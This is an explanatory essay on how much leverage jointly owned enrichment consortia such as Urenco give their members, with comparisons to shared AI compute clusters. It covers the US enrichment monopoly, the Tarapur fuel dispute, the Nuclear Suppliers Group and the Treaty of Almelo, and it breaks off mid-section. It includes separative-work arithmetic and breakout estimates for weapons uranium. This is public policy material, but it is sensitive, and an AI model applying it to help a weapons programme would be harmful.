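# Scarce uranium enrichment, widely available AI compute, and the leverage of jointly owned facilities

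## Why a consortium's leverage depends on what its members can get elsewhere

Urenco enriches uranium. Enrichment turns mined uranium into fuel for most nuclear reactors, and can also turn it into material for bombs. The British and Dutch governments and two German utilities, E.On and RWE, own Urenco. It is the best-known example of a consortium, an organisation through which several states or their companies own and govern one facility or technology. People who want several states to jointly own the most powerful AI computing centres often cite Urenco as a model.

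The comparison assumes that joint ownership restrains the owners. Perhaps it does, but only if members lack a good alternative to the shared facility, a condition the comparison tends to leave out. Leverage is the ability to change what a member or customer does by threatening to withhold something it needs, so it is weak against a member that can rent, buy or build the same thing elsewhere. The best of these alternatives is the member's outside option.

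### Enrichment, clusters and training runs

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the slightly lighter variant that can keep a chain reaction going. Most reactors need fuel with up to about 5 per cent uranium-235, and enrichment raises the share. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, by the physicist John Holdren, describes how operators feed uranium in gas form into centrifuges whose rotors spin at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, the gas near the axis becomes very slightly richer in uranium-235, and a pipe carries it to the next machine. Because each centrifuge adds so little, a plant links hundreds or thousands of them.

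The chain can physically enrich uranium beyond 5 per cent. Uranium counts as low-enriched below 20 per cent and as highly enriched at 20 per cent or above. Friess, Kütt and colleagues, in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, give more than 90 per cent as the usual level for weapons, because it keeps the mass of the explosive small. FAS's *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* compares an enrichment plant to a pump. A pump of a given power can lift a lot of water a little way or a little water a long way. Likewise, a plant of a given size can enrich a lot of uranium slightly, for a reactor, or a little uranium highly, for a bomb.

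The separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort, and companies state both plant capacity and contracts in it. Habib, Jain and colleagues (2006), in *Stemming the Spread of Enrichment Technology*, give the formula for one kilogram of product:

SWU = V(p) − V(t) − F × [V(f) − V(t)], where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

Here p, f and t are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, in the uranium fed in and in the depleted remainder (the "tails"), and F = (p − t) / (f − t) is the number of kilograms of feed. With natural uranium as feed and tails of 0.3 per cent, a kilogram at 5 per cent takes 7.3 SWU and a kilogram at 93 per cent takes 202. Holdren estimates that an implosion bomb, which uses explosives to compress its core, needs about 25 kilograms at 93 per cent. Producing that much takes about 5,050 SWU, whereas a large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU every year.

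A plant that can fuel one reactor is far larger than a weapons programme requires. Glaser (2007), in *Making Highly Enriched Uranium*, found that a plant with a capacity of 130,000 SWU a year could make either 20 tonnes of reactor fuel in a year or 654 kilograms of weapons uranium, enough for 25 to 50 bombs. Starting from a stock of reactor fuel saves time, since Holdren calculates that enriching uranium to 5 per cent takes 71 per cent of the work needed to reach 93 per cent. In Glaser's example, the plant needs 40 days to make 100 kilograms of weapons uranium from natural uranium and 8 days to make it from its own reactor fuel, plus some time to flush and rearrange the machines. Enrichment plants in states without nuclear weapons therefore operate under safeguards, the inspections and accounting used to check that nuclear material stays in declared peaceful use.

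An AI cluster is a large number of specialised chips, connected by a fast network so that they can work on a single job. Compute is the processing capacity of such chips, whether the user owns or rents them. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its billions of internal numbers until its output fits a vast body of examples, and a frontier training run uses about as much compute as the largest models of its time. The same chips can afterwards answer users' questions or train something else, so a cluster, like a centrifuge hall, can be put to different uses. But each bomb takes twenty-five kilograms of weapons uranium, whereas a finished model is a file that its holder can copy and run on other machines, so a member might need to misuse a shared cluster only once.

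### What a consortium might restrain

The word "restraint" covers at least three things here, and joint ownership bears on them very unequally.

A consortium may prevent misuse of the shared facility itself, such as a host state expelling the other owners' staff and enriching uranium to 90 per cent. Joint ownership works most directly against this kind of misuse. In *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a joint committee of the US National Academies and the Russian Academy of Sciences argued that having several owners and an international staff makes a plant more transparent and raises the political barrier to using it for weapons.

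A consortium may also hope to govern what a member does elsewhere, such as in a secret plant at home, but foreign staff at the shared facility do not see that plant. Habib and colleagues point out that centrifuges are well suited to secret plants, because a state with a declared peaceful plant can install the same machines at an undeclared site.

Finally, a consortium can influence customers and non-members, who have no seat on the board, only through its terms of sale. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2009) reviewed twelve proposals for placing parts of the fuel industry under multinational arrangements. Many offered guaranteed fuel to states that met non-proliferation criteria, but Yudin thought this gave customers only a modest incentive to take part, because the commercial market already supplied them reliably. Every proposal had come from the suppliers' side, and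 the prospective customers were lukewarm.

### The cheapest route to a forbidden use

A simple model brings out what these cases have in common. It is this reference's own, and deliberately crude. Suppose that a member would gain G from some use that the consortium forbids. It can misuse the shared facility, at a cost M that includes the practical obstacles, the risk of discovery and whatever punishment follows. Or it can go outside. Then it pays a price P for outside capacity and runs a risk q that the consortium finds out and expels it, which would cost it L. The member takes the cheaper route, so it complies only if

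G < M and G < P + qL.

L is the value of the service the member would lose or the extra cost of replacing that service, whichever is smaller. Joint ownership raises M but does not directly change P or L. Abundant capacity lowers both P and L, because a member that can easily rent or buy capacity for the forbidden use can usually replace the lost service in the same market.

In an example with invented numbers, five states share an AI cluster, and one of them wants to train a model that the charter prohibits. The gain from training it is 100, misuse of the shared cluster would cause a loss of 150, and the chance of expulsion is one half.

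| Situation | Cost of misuse (M) | Outside capacity (P) | Expected loss from expulsion (qL) | Cost of going outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity scarce, service hard to replace | 150 | 90 | ½ × 80 = 40 | 130 | Complies |
| Capacity scarce, service easy to replace | 150 | 90 | ½ × 10 = 5 | 95 | Goes outside |
| Capacity abundant, service easy to replace | 150 | 30 | ½ × 10 = 5 | 35 | Goes outside |

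In the bottom row, the owners could add guards and inspectors until misuse of the shared cluster cost 1,000, and the member would still train its model elsewhere. To deter it, they would have to raise its loss from expulsion above 140. Half of that loss, added to the 30 for outside capacity, would then outweigh the gain of 100. This would mean threatening something besides the loss of the cluster, such as the loss of trade or an alliance. An exclusivity rule, which bars members from carrying on the same activity outside the consortium, does not change this calculation. It makes the outside run a breach, but a member will weigh that breach by q and L like any other.

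The model leaves out at least three effects, all of which the National Academies' committee mentions. Daily contact with foreign staff might make it harder for a host state to move its experts to a secret plant unnoticed, in which case joint ownership makes going outside harder after all. But a mixed staff can also carry knowledge home, which makes going outside easier. Finally, membership may reduce G. After joining Russia's international enrichment centre at Angarsk, Kazakhstan indicated that it no longer wanted an enrichment plant of its own. This is some evidence that a share in profits and supply can remove a commercial motive, but it is poor evidence about a member that wants weapons, which the share does not provide.

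The harm expulsion would do also depends on the market. World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* quotes a Urenco executive who recalls that around 2020 there was ample spare capacity and the company was planning to shrink. A state that lost its supplier then would have found others able to replace it. By the end of 2025, Urenco had an order book of €21.3 billion, with deliveries into the 2040s. New capacity also takes years to build. According to IPFM's *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026), the large extension that Urenco began building in New Mexico in August 2026 should deliver its first product in 2032.

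The European Union's experience with Russian enrichment gives some idea of the friction in switching suppliers. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many European utilities tried to diversify away from Russian supply. According to the Euratom Supply Agency, plants inside the EU provided 73 per cent of the enrichment that EU utilities bought in 2025, up from 64 per cent the year before. Russia still provided 23 per cent, slightly more in absolute terms than in 2024. But the utilities had enough uranium in stock for more than three reactor reloads on average, so even a complete cut-off would have taken years to affect their reactors. L in this market is therefore neither negligible nor very large.

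### Scarce capacity and scarce suppliers

In the model, P is the price that a supplier willing to serve the forbidden use would charge. This is different from the market price, and in enrichment the gap between them has grown large.

The 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) lists fourteen states with significant enrichment plants. Eleven have at least one in operation: Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, the Netherlands, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Japan's plant has enriched nothing since 2019, and there is no evidence of production at Argentina's. The condition of Iran's plants has been uncertain since Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025 and again in early 2026.

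Four companies hold nearly all enrichment capacity. The shares below are calculated from SIPRI's figures for each plant, using the midpoint of its range for China. The last column gives the 2025 projection from the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, an industry reference page.

| Company | Plants in | Capacity in 2025, million SWU a year (SIPRI) | Share | World Nuclear Association |
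|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosatom | Russia | 29.0 | 44% | 27.1 |
| Urenco | Germany, Netherlands, UK, US | 17.5 | 27% | 17.9 |
| CNNC | China | about 11.2 | 17% | 10.0 |
| Orano | France | 7.5 | 11% | 7.5 |
| Others | | about 0.1 | under 1% | 0.4 |
| World | | about 65 | | 62.9 |

China's share is rising fast. Using satellite images, Zhang (2026) expects two new plants to raise the country's capacity to about 14.4 million SWU by late 2026 or 2027, and a third to add 1.5 to 2 million more.

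Enriching the uranium for one bomb takes 5,050 SWU, which is about 0.008 per cent of a year's world capacity, or some forty minutes of the world's enrichment work. Glaser's rounder figure of 6,000 SWU is also under 0.01 per cent. At the March 2016 spot price of $60 per SWU, the enrichment would have cost about $300,000. A lack of world capacity is therefore not what makes weapons uranium hard for a government to buy.

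Yet no commercial plant would sell enrichment to a state that wanted a bomb. Most of the trade is toll enrichment, in which the customer supplies uranium and pays the plant to enrich it to an agreed level. Regulators cap that level. Most plants operate under a limit of 5 per cent, according to the World Nuclear Association. Urenco's plant in New Mexico has been licensed for up to 10 per cent since 2025, and Centrus, a small American producer, may go up to 20 per cent. Urenco's owners also have their own rules.

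The glut of the 2010s is a fair test of whether sellers' terms held only because enrichment was scarce. Demand fell after the Fukushima accident, but operators kept their centrifuges running because stopping them is costly, and the spot price of enrichment dropped from $160 in 2010 to $60 in 2016. If sellers were ever going to relax their terms, one would expect it then. According to the World Nuclear Association, they instead used the idle capacity to extract more uranium-235 from each tonne of feed and sold the uranium they saved. Despite the fall in the market price, P did not change for a would-be bomb-maker.

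The refusal is not absolute. Russia supplies highly enriched fuel for China's new breeder reactors from a dedicated production line, under a 2019 contract. Zhang notes that because the reactors use Russian fuel and technology, China may not use the material they produce for military purposes. The exception therefore comes with a condition, and it was made for a buyer that already has nuclear weapons and large enrichment plants.

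Supply from outside a consortium may be hard to get because there is too little capacity, or because nobody will provide it without conditions. In enrichment, most of the restraint came from the conditions. They worked because all the large sellers imposed them. If Urenco alone had refused a customer, that customer would have gone to one of its three competitors. A similar assessment for compute has to start with who owns the chips and who rents them out, and it will be misleading if it counts the chips but ignores the conditions their owners set.

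Conditions of sale do not bind a state that builds its own enrichment plant, but building one rarely makes sense for a state that only wants fuel. Habib and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a year's enrichment for a large reactor cost about $11 million on the market, whereas a country developing its own centrifuges could expect to spend billions of dollars over decades to reach a competitive design. They suggested that a national plant was reasonable only for a country with about ten large reactors. A weapons programme does not have to compete on price, and its plant can be small and hard to detect. Glaser estimated that a plant producing enough material for one bomb a year would fit into about 160 square metres, and a centrifuge plant has no recognisable building, heat signature or emissions that would reveal it. Some states have also found suppliers who would sell them centrifuges, though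 not enriched uranium, without conditions. Libya, for example, bought ready-made centrifuges from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

North Korea shows that even a small outside option can be enough to free a state from suppliers' leverage. In June 2026 its leader visited a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon. IPFM's *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports an estimate by the verification research group VERTIC that the country's plants have a combined capacity of about 90,900 SWU a year, enough to produce some 375 kilograms of weapons uranium. That is about 0.14 per cent of world capacity and too little to fuel one large reactor, but at 25 kilograms per bomb it is enough for fifteen bombs a year. Because North Korea buys no enrichment from anyone, no supplier can put pressure on it by cutting it off.

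## The United States as near-sole supplier of enrichment, and how it lost that position

North Korea escaped its suppliers' leverage by enriching uranium at home, while Western Europe did so partly by finding other sellers. From the mid-1950s until the early 1970s, the United States was practically the only seller of enrichment outside the Soviet bloc. That period is the closest the enrichment business has come to a clean test of what a sole supplier can demand.

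### Fuel with conditions attached

Neff and Jacoby (1979), in *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, trace the American monopoly on enrichment to plants that the United States had built for weapons in the 1940s and that later had spare capacity. In 1955 the United States began to sell or lease enriched uranium to other governments under bilateral Agreements for Cooperation, and it signed 22 of these that year.

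The agreements generally required peaceful use, safeguards and inspection. Washington also kept a right to approve any transfer to a third country and any plan for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and like highly enriched uranium it can serve as the core of a bomb. Neff and Jacoby call such terms the "sovereign" cost of a purchase, meaning the freedom of action a buyer gives up in addition to the money. At first this seemed a small concession. Everyone expected plutonium to become an ordinary reactor fuel, so buyers did not see the American right of approval as a power to refuse.

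Even then, countries could avoid the monopoly by using reactors that run on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment. By 1966 Canada had sold such reactors to India and Pakistan, and Britain had sold them to Japan and Spain. The plutonium for India's first nuclear explosion, in May 1974, came from CIRUS, a Canadian research reactor of this type, so control of enrichment gave Washington no hold over the reactor. The United States had supplied the heavy water that CIRUS needed, in return for a promise of peaceful use. But no international inspection covered the reactor, as Milhollin (1987) points out in *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, and India called its explosion peaceful.

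### How buyers found other sellers

In 1964 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear fuel, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American plants, began to offer toll enrichment of uranium bought abroad. Customers still had to use American plants, so the United States lost none of its market. But the change made the trade look commercial, just as German, French and Swedish firms were preparing to sell reactors in competition with Westinghouse and General Electric. The European firms' customers would depend on the American government for fuel. According to Neff and Jacoby, such worries increased European interest in building enrichment plants.

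The Soviet Union started selling first. In 1970 European utilities and reactor companies began signing contracts with its export agency, Techsnabexport, for deliveries between 1974 and 1990. West Germany bought the most, and the other customers included Italy, Sweden and Britain. France arranged its own purchase in 1971, although the treaty that founded Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, gave a common supply agency the exclusive right to contract for nuclear materials. The European Court of Justice ruled against France, but the ruling had little effect. An exclusivity rule alone evidently does little to stop a member from accepting a good outside offer.

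Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco in 1970, and a French-led group of countries founded Eurodif in 1972. Between those dates, the United States proposed its own multinational enrichment venture, partly because it worried about the spread of the centrifuge. However, it insisted on protecting American sales of components and keeping every market open to American enrichment. The proposal also seemed likely to bring more European technology to the United States than American technology to Europe. It mostly confirmed the suspicion that American talk of security hid commercial ambition.

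Then the United States ran out of enrichment to sell. Its older contracts covered whatever a reactor needed. From September 1973 the Commission required new customers to commit eight years before a reactor's first load of fuel, and soon afterwards to commit to about ten years of reloads, with heavy penalties for cancelling. By July 1974 it had signed such contracts for 166,000 megawatts of reactor capacity, about a quarter of it foreign. It had not filled requests for another 91,000 megawatts, 82 per cent of which came from foreign customers. It stopped accepting orders that year.

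Much of this demand was not real, because the new terms had pushed utilities to order early and in large amounts. The Commission offered some of the disappointed customers contracts that depended on the United States going ahead with plutonium as a reactor fuel. President Nixon promised in August 1974 to honour these contracts regardless of that decision, but 25 of the 27 holders eventually gave them up. By mid-1976 the fixed contracts covered nearly 79,000 megawatts of foreign capacity, so many foreign customers did get American enrichment after all. But by then the closure had damaged their confidence in the United States as a long-term supplier.

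The closure gave customers a reason to commit to the new Urenco and Eurodif plants, but it cannot have caused the two consortia to form, since they were already four and two years old. Both charged considerably more than the Americans, so buyers were in effect paying a premium for an alternative supplier. The American position had been strongest when the single seller had plenty of capacity, and it weakened when that seller ran short.

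The loss was slow to show in market shares. Neff and Jacoby found that in early 1979 American contracts still served roughly 90 per cent of demand outside the centrally planned economies. But the Soviet Union was about to supply Western Europe with as much enrichment as the United States did. Urenco had been delivering since 1976, and Eurodif was due to start in 1979 and quickly reach about half of American capacity. Supply soon exceeded demand. Italy's quarter of Eurodif's output was enough for 23,000 megawatts of reactors, but Italy expected to have at most 4,000 by the mid-1980s. By 2025 the only large enrichment plant in the United States belonged to Urenco.

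The consortia that people now cite as models of restraint were therefore a way for their members to escape restrictions imposed by the United States. The members still cared about proliferation. Urenco's contracts required government approval before a customer passed material on, and Eurodif's reserved a similar right. The Dutch parliament wanted tighter safeguards on Urenco's planned deliveries to Brazil than the British and German governments did. Customers who switched to European suppliers still had to accept the basic conditions, but Washington could no longer count on adding new ones.

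### The 1978 Act and the Tarapur reactors

Congress nevertheless added export conditions, alarmed by India's nuclear explosion and by West Germany's agreement in June 1975 to sell Brazil an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 made exports to states without nuclear weapons conditional on full-scope safeguards, which cover all of the buyer's peaceful nuclear activities, not only its imports. The Act also required American consent before a buyer reprocessed, further enriched or passed on the material, and directed the President to renegotiate existing agreements accordingly.

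Canada had just tried something similar with uranium, with mixed results. In 1977 it stopped exports to Japan and the Euratom countries to obtain new conditions. Japan granted it a right of consent over reprocessing, but the Euratom countries conceded only notice and consultation, for an interim period. The embargo never threatened anyone's electricity supply, as Canadian officials had made sure beforehand. But it held up contracts worth more than $300 million, and Canada's own uranium industry pressed for a settlement.

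General Electric had supplied two reactors, with a combined output of about 380 megawatts, for India's power station at Tarapur, near Bombay. The Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* notes that India had passed over a French offer of reactors without safeguards and accepted the American conditions because the United States offered a favourable loan.

The 1963 agreement, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reprinted in *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971), was to last thirty years. India promised to run the station only on American enriched uranium and not to use the fuel or the reactors for military purposes. It could reprocess the used fuel in its own plants only after both governments had determined that safeguards would work there. India also put on record that it accepted safeguards on the reactors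 only because they would burn only American fuel. If Washington threatened to stop the fuel, India could therefore counter that the safeguards would lapse too.

Deliveries had been late since 1975. After 1980 the Act barred further exports to India, which refused full-scope safeguards. India warned that a halt in deliveries would cancel the existing safeguards. Milhollin thinks India was probably bluffing, since its legal case was weak and other suppliers would have imposed even stricter controls. Rather than test the threat, the United States proposed in July 1982 that France take over the deliveries under the 1963 agreement. The first French shipment arrived in May 1983.

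| Condition | Before the change of supplier | Under French supply, 1983–93 |
|---|---|---|
| No military use of fuel or reactors | In the 1963 agreement | Survived |
| Safeguards at Tarapur | In the 1963 agreement, run by the IAEA from 1971 | Survived |
| American say over reprocessing | In the 1963 agreement, but India disputed its extent | Survived on paper, still disputed |
| American fuel only | In the 1963 agreement | Gave way to French fuel |
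| Safeguards and peaceful use after 1993 | Washington said yes, India said no | Still disputed |
| Safeguards on all Indian facilities | Required by the 1978 Act, refused by India | Not required until France adopted the same demand |

Milhollin maintains that the American right to approve reprocessing survived the change of supplier. But India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament in October 1982 that the French had no difficulty with India reprocessing the fuel, according to Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). The two accounts are compatible, because France could decline to object on its own behalf but could not waive a right that belonged to the United States. In practice, however, the supplier actually delivering fuel no longer backed the American position. France at first asked for safeguards to continue after 1993, which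 Rao rejected. An editorial of the time, Girilal Jain Archive's *Indo-French Ties*, reports that France finally agreed to supply on the same terms as the United States.

Washington itself brought France in, so France was not a rival supplier undercutting it. Washington gave up its new demand to keep the conditions it already had. India also did not have a range of sellers to choose from. Piloo Mody, a member of parliament, said in the same debate that almost nobody would sell India this fuel on the 1963 terms, perhaps not even the Soviet Union.

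India could hold out because it stood to lose little. All its other nuclear power stations ran on natural uranium, which it could supply itself, as Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told the upper house that July (Rajya Sabha, 1982). India also highly valued its freedom to make weapons. Milhollin describes how it left a finished reactor at Madras idle for two years in the early 1980s because importing heavy water for it would have meant accepting a peaceful-use condition.

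Events in 1993 support this reading. France had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the year before. The treaty, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to forgo them and accept full-scope safeguards. France now wanted India to accept such safeguards too. Business India (1993) reported that India refused and that France therefore ended supply when the contract expired in October. The 1963 agreement and its attached safeguards agreement expired on 24 October, so continued inspection needed a new legal basis. India had already told the IAEA that it planned to keep Tarapur running for many years on a mixture of uranium and plutonium from reprocessed fuel. France and the United States were by then making the same demand, but India still refused. Their refusal to sell may have strengthened India's case for reprocessing, which the United States opposed.

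### Competition between suppliers and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe offers the most developed theory of supplier competition in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). She argues that nuclear weapons spread more easily when many suppliers compete, because a supplier that insists on strict terms risks losing the contract to one that does not. Great powers try to prevent this by organising the suppliers into a cartel, and they succeed more often when their own rivalry is mild.

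India in the 1950s is her main example of a buyer exploiting competition. It let the British know enough about its talks with France to worry them, and in 1955 Britain handed over the design of a research reactor on better terms than the French had offered. India also accepted an invitation to Moscow while it was negotiating with the Americans, and left them unsure of the outcome.

To test the theory more broadly, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Of the ten states that had acquired nuclear weapons by 2014, seven did so by 1974, while the superpowers were too hostile to each other to organise the market. Two more acquired them between 1975 and 1990. After that only North Korea did, and South Africa gave up its weapons.

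The pattern fits, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. There are only ten cases, and two of the early seven, the United States and Britain, are not on her own list of countries whose programmes the market helped. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also came into force shortly before the slowdown and may have contributed to it. Her counts cover sales of whole facilities but not fuel, so they are evidence about whether a state could buy the means to make its own bomb material, and only indirectly about how much power a seller of reactor fuel had over its customers.

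The second half of Gheorghe's argument is that suppliers recovered their leverage by agreeing on common conditions. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began to meet in London, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They listed materials and equipment that they would export only with assurances of non-explosive use, safeguards and physical protection. They also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. The group has no treaty, and each government adopts the guidelines as its own export policy. A buyer that changes supplier should therefore face the same terms, as with the enrichment plants' own conditions of sale.

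South Korea is the best evidence that this can succeed. In the early 1970s, worried that American troops would leave, it tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France and heavy-water reactors from Canada. The United States persuaded France to withdraw in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and Washington threatened to cut off finance for reactors it had already sold. In January 1976 South Korea began to back down. The suppliers had to agree, since any one of them could have spoiled the effort. But they were also threatening to withhold things South Korea badly wanted, including American money, whereas India could manage without fuel for Tarapur.

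For many years the common conditions were also looser than those of the 1978 Act. In the late 1970s France opposed making full-scope safeguards a requirement, and the group adopted the requirement for new exports only after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991. France could therefore belong to the group and still supply India. The members found a rule against selling enrichment technology harder to accept. Gheorghe writes that they agreed in the 1990s to ban sales of enrichment plants, but this is hard to reconcile with later events. In 2004 President Bush proposed that they refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state without a full-scale working plant. According to Goodby, in *Internationalizing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, even close American allies rejected the idea because they did not want a permanent division between states that may enrich and states that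 may not. The members moved instead towards criteria that a buyer would have to meet. Actual sales have been rare, so members have shown more restraint in practice than the formal rule requires.

The group also cannot bind suppliers outside it. North Korea and Iran both obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan, which was not a member, and that one supplier was enough for each of them. Gheorghe treats the two countries as exceptions that show how few other sources were left, which is a fair point about the number of suppliers.

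She expects agreement to become harder as more great powers compete. Brennan (2025), in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Leadership*, adds that the United States is losing its dominance in nuclear exports, and with it the ability to steer non-proliferation norms. However, Washington and Moscow kept cooperating in the group until the end of the Cold War, which gives some reason to doubt that rivalry alone would break it up.

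## Urenco and Britain's 2026 request for military enrichment

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group follow common export rules while their companies compete. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany formed a closer partnership in 1970 by agreeing in a treaty to develop and sell centrifuge enrichment only together. This gave each government some power over what the others did with the technology. In June 2026 Britain asked Urenco to help it produce fuel for military reactors. Britain's partners probably have the means to refuse, but there is little sign that they will.

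### Why three governments pooled their centrifuges

The three partners had each begun centrifuge research on their own, and by 1961 each had made it a state secret. British engineers concluded in the late 1960s that centrifuges would enrich uranium more cheaply than gaseous diffusion, an older method that forces the gas through porous barriers and uses far more electricity. According to a critical history of Urenco by Dirk Bannink, of the Dutch nuclear documentation centre Laka, the partners expected nuclear power to grow fast and did not want to rely on American fuel. Britain and West Germany also wanted to reprocess used fuel without needing American consent. In Bannink's view, having their own enrichment industry also kept a route to nuclear weapons open.

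Pooling spread the expense and technical risk among the three countries. The Dutch state alone put 1.2 billion guilders (about €530 million) into Urenco between 1970 and 1983. In December 1968 all seventy centrifuges in a Dutch test installation imploded at once, and the government hid this from the British and the Germans, with whom it was negotiating. In 1973 the partners' evaluation committee abandoned the Dutch design, and the plant at Almelo, in the eastern Netherlands, switched to a German one. The Netherlands probably needed the partnership more than the other two did.

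West Germany was the partner that aroused suspicion, and Dutch communists warned that the project would help it build a bomb. West Germany had renounced the production of nuclear weapons in the Paris Agreements of 1954, which also barred it from possessing uranium enriched above 2.1 per cent. Its first centrifuge plant was at Almelo, in the Netherlands. Bannink writes that this may have been because of the post-war restrictions or the negotiations then under way about West Germany joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

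### What the Treaty of Almelo forbids

The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, one day before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) explains clause by clause how the Almelo treaty's main restrictions bind its members unequally.

| Article | Restriction | What it leaves open |
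|---|---|---|
| III(1)(a) | No commercial use of the gas centrifuge outside the partnership | Non-commercial use, including a military plant |
| VI(1) | Members without nuclear weapons may not use the shared technology to make them | Britain, which has nuclear weapons |
| VI(2) | Joint enterprises may not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear explosives | Highly enriched uranium for submarine reactors, and any plant outside the joint enterprises |
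| VII(1) | Joint facilities must operate under "appropriate safeguards procedures" | Material that Britain withdraws from inspection, as its agreement with the IAEA allows |

Article III stops a member from competing commercially with Urenco, which protected the other members' investments, but it does not stop a member from building centrifuges for its own navy.

The safeguards clause is weaker for Britain for a different reason. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, Britain does not have to accept full-scope safeguards and offers its civil material for inspection voluntarily. The International Panel on Fissile Materials thinks the treaty would prevent Britain from taking the joint plant at Capenhurst, in north-west England, off the list of inspected sites. But Britain could lawfully withdraw from inspection any material the plant produced for military use.

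A Joint Committee of representatives from the three governments supervises Urenco. The committee takes every decision by consensus, so each government has a veto (Hibbs and Rengifo, *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, 2013). Urenco's board runs the business but needs the committee's approval for anything that falls under the treaty. All three governments must agree to a plant in a new country or a sale of shares.

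The attempted sale that Hibbs and Rengifo were writing about shows how the veto works in practice. Britain wanted to sell its third to reduce the national debt, and the German utilities RWE and E.ON wanted to sell theirs because Germany was giving up nuclear power. The Netherlands agreed in principle in May 2013 but asked for strong powers over any future owner, including the power to dismiss directors and suspend voting rights, which prospective buyers found unattractive. The plan had failed by late 2016, according to Bannink, because the shareholders wanted to sell and still keep control of the technology.

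Outsiders cannot tell how often a government has used its veto on security grounds. Laka sued for the Joint Committee's papers on one case, but an Amsterdam court ruled that the treaty's secrecy requirement outweighs Dutch disclosure law.

### The Brazil dispute

In the late 1970s Urenco's partners disagreed over safeguards on its planned deliveries to Brazil, then a military dictatorship, and the dispute soon reached the Dutch public. On 4 March 1978 between 45,000 and 50,000 people marched in Almelo against an expansion of the plant there, and the Brazilian order was an important reason for the turnout.

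Under a consensus rule, the strictest member's power to withhold consent depends on what the other members can do without it. According to Bannink, the Joint Committee secretly agreed in 1974 and 1977 that a plant could be built in West Germany once Urenco's total capacity reached 2 million SWU a year. In March 1978 the German partner applied for a permit to build at Gronau, 40 kilometres from Almelo. In June the Dutch parliament approved the expansion of Almelo, assuming that this would keep a plant out of West Germany, but Gronau opened in 1985.

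The treaty also lets any member leave on a year's notice after its first ten years, which ended in 1981. Most observers assumed that one departure would end the treaty and the joint control over centrifuge secrets. Bannink writes that members came to use threats of termination to force decisions, as in the Brazil dispute. Such a threat works best for a member that can manage alone. West Germany had a working centrifuge design and would soon have its own plant, while the Netherlands was running German machines.

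Brazil did become a customer, and is in the list of countries using Urenco's services that Bannink compiled around 2020. The Dutch objections led the allies to argue openly about the conditions of supply. That would have been very unlikely if West Germany had been selling alone, but it is harder to show that joint ownership stopped anything.

### How much restraint came from joint ownership

Germany's environment ministry, the Bundesumweltministerium, calls Urenco an international model for non-proliferation, citing its three-nation ownership, its plants in all three countries and its interlocking controls. Whether Urenco deserves that credit depends on how much protection against proliferation would remain if the three governments dissolved it and ran their plants separately.

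Most of the restraint on Germany and the Netherlands would remain. Both would still belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and rely on allies who do not want them to have nuclear weapons. Inspection would hardly change either. According to the Bundesregierung's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der Uranium Enrichment Company* (2026), the German government's answer to parliament in March, the IAEA checks the uranium at all of Urenco's sites, together with Euratom in Germany and the Netherlands and the national nuclear regulators in Britain and the United States. The government adds that it monitors the company jointly with its partners for non-proliferation and leaves commercial decisions to the management.

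The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer (2019), the lower house of parliament, that its conditions for exporting enriched uranium outside the EU follow from the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Joint ownership probably mattered more early on. West Germany and the Netherlands did not ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1975, so for several years Article VI of the Almelo treaty bound them in a way that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not yet. Since then, joint ownership has mainly given the partners a shared say over who may have the technology. This did not keep centrifuges scarce, because A. Q. Khan's theft of Urenco's designs in the 1970s helped several countries build their own. For that reason, Pollack (2011), in *Rethinking Multinational Consortia*, considers Urenco a poor model.

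The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows Britain to have nuclear weapons, and Euratom has not covered it since it left the European Union. Any power its partners have to restrain a British military programme must therefore come from the Treaty of Almelo, the later Treaty of Cardiff or their shares in Urenco.

### The closed plant in New Mexico

Urenco's American plant shows how owners can build a factory in another country without giving that country the means to build a second one. A 1992 treaty signed in Washington let the three governments transfer classified information to the United States and applied the Almelo conditions to the new plant, which opened in 2010.

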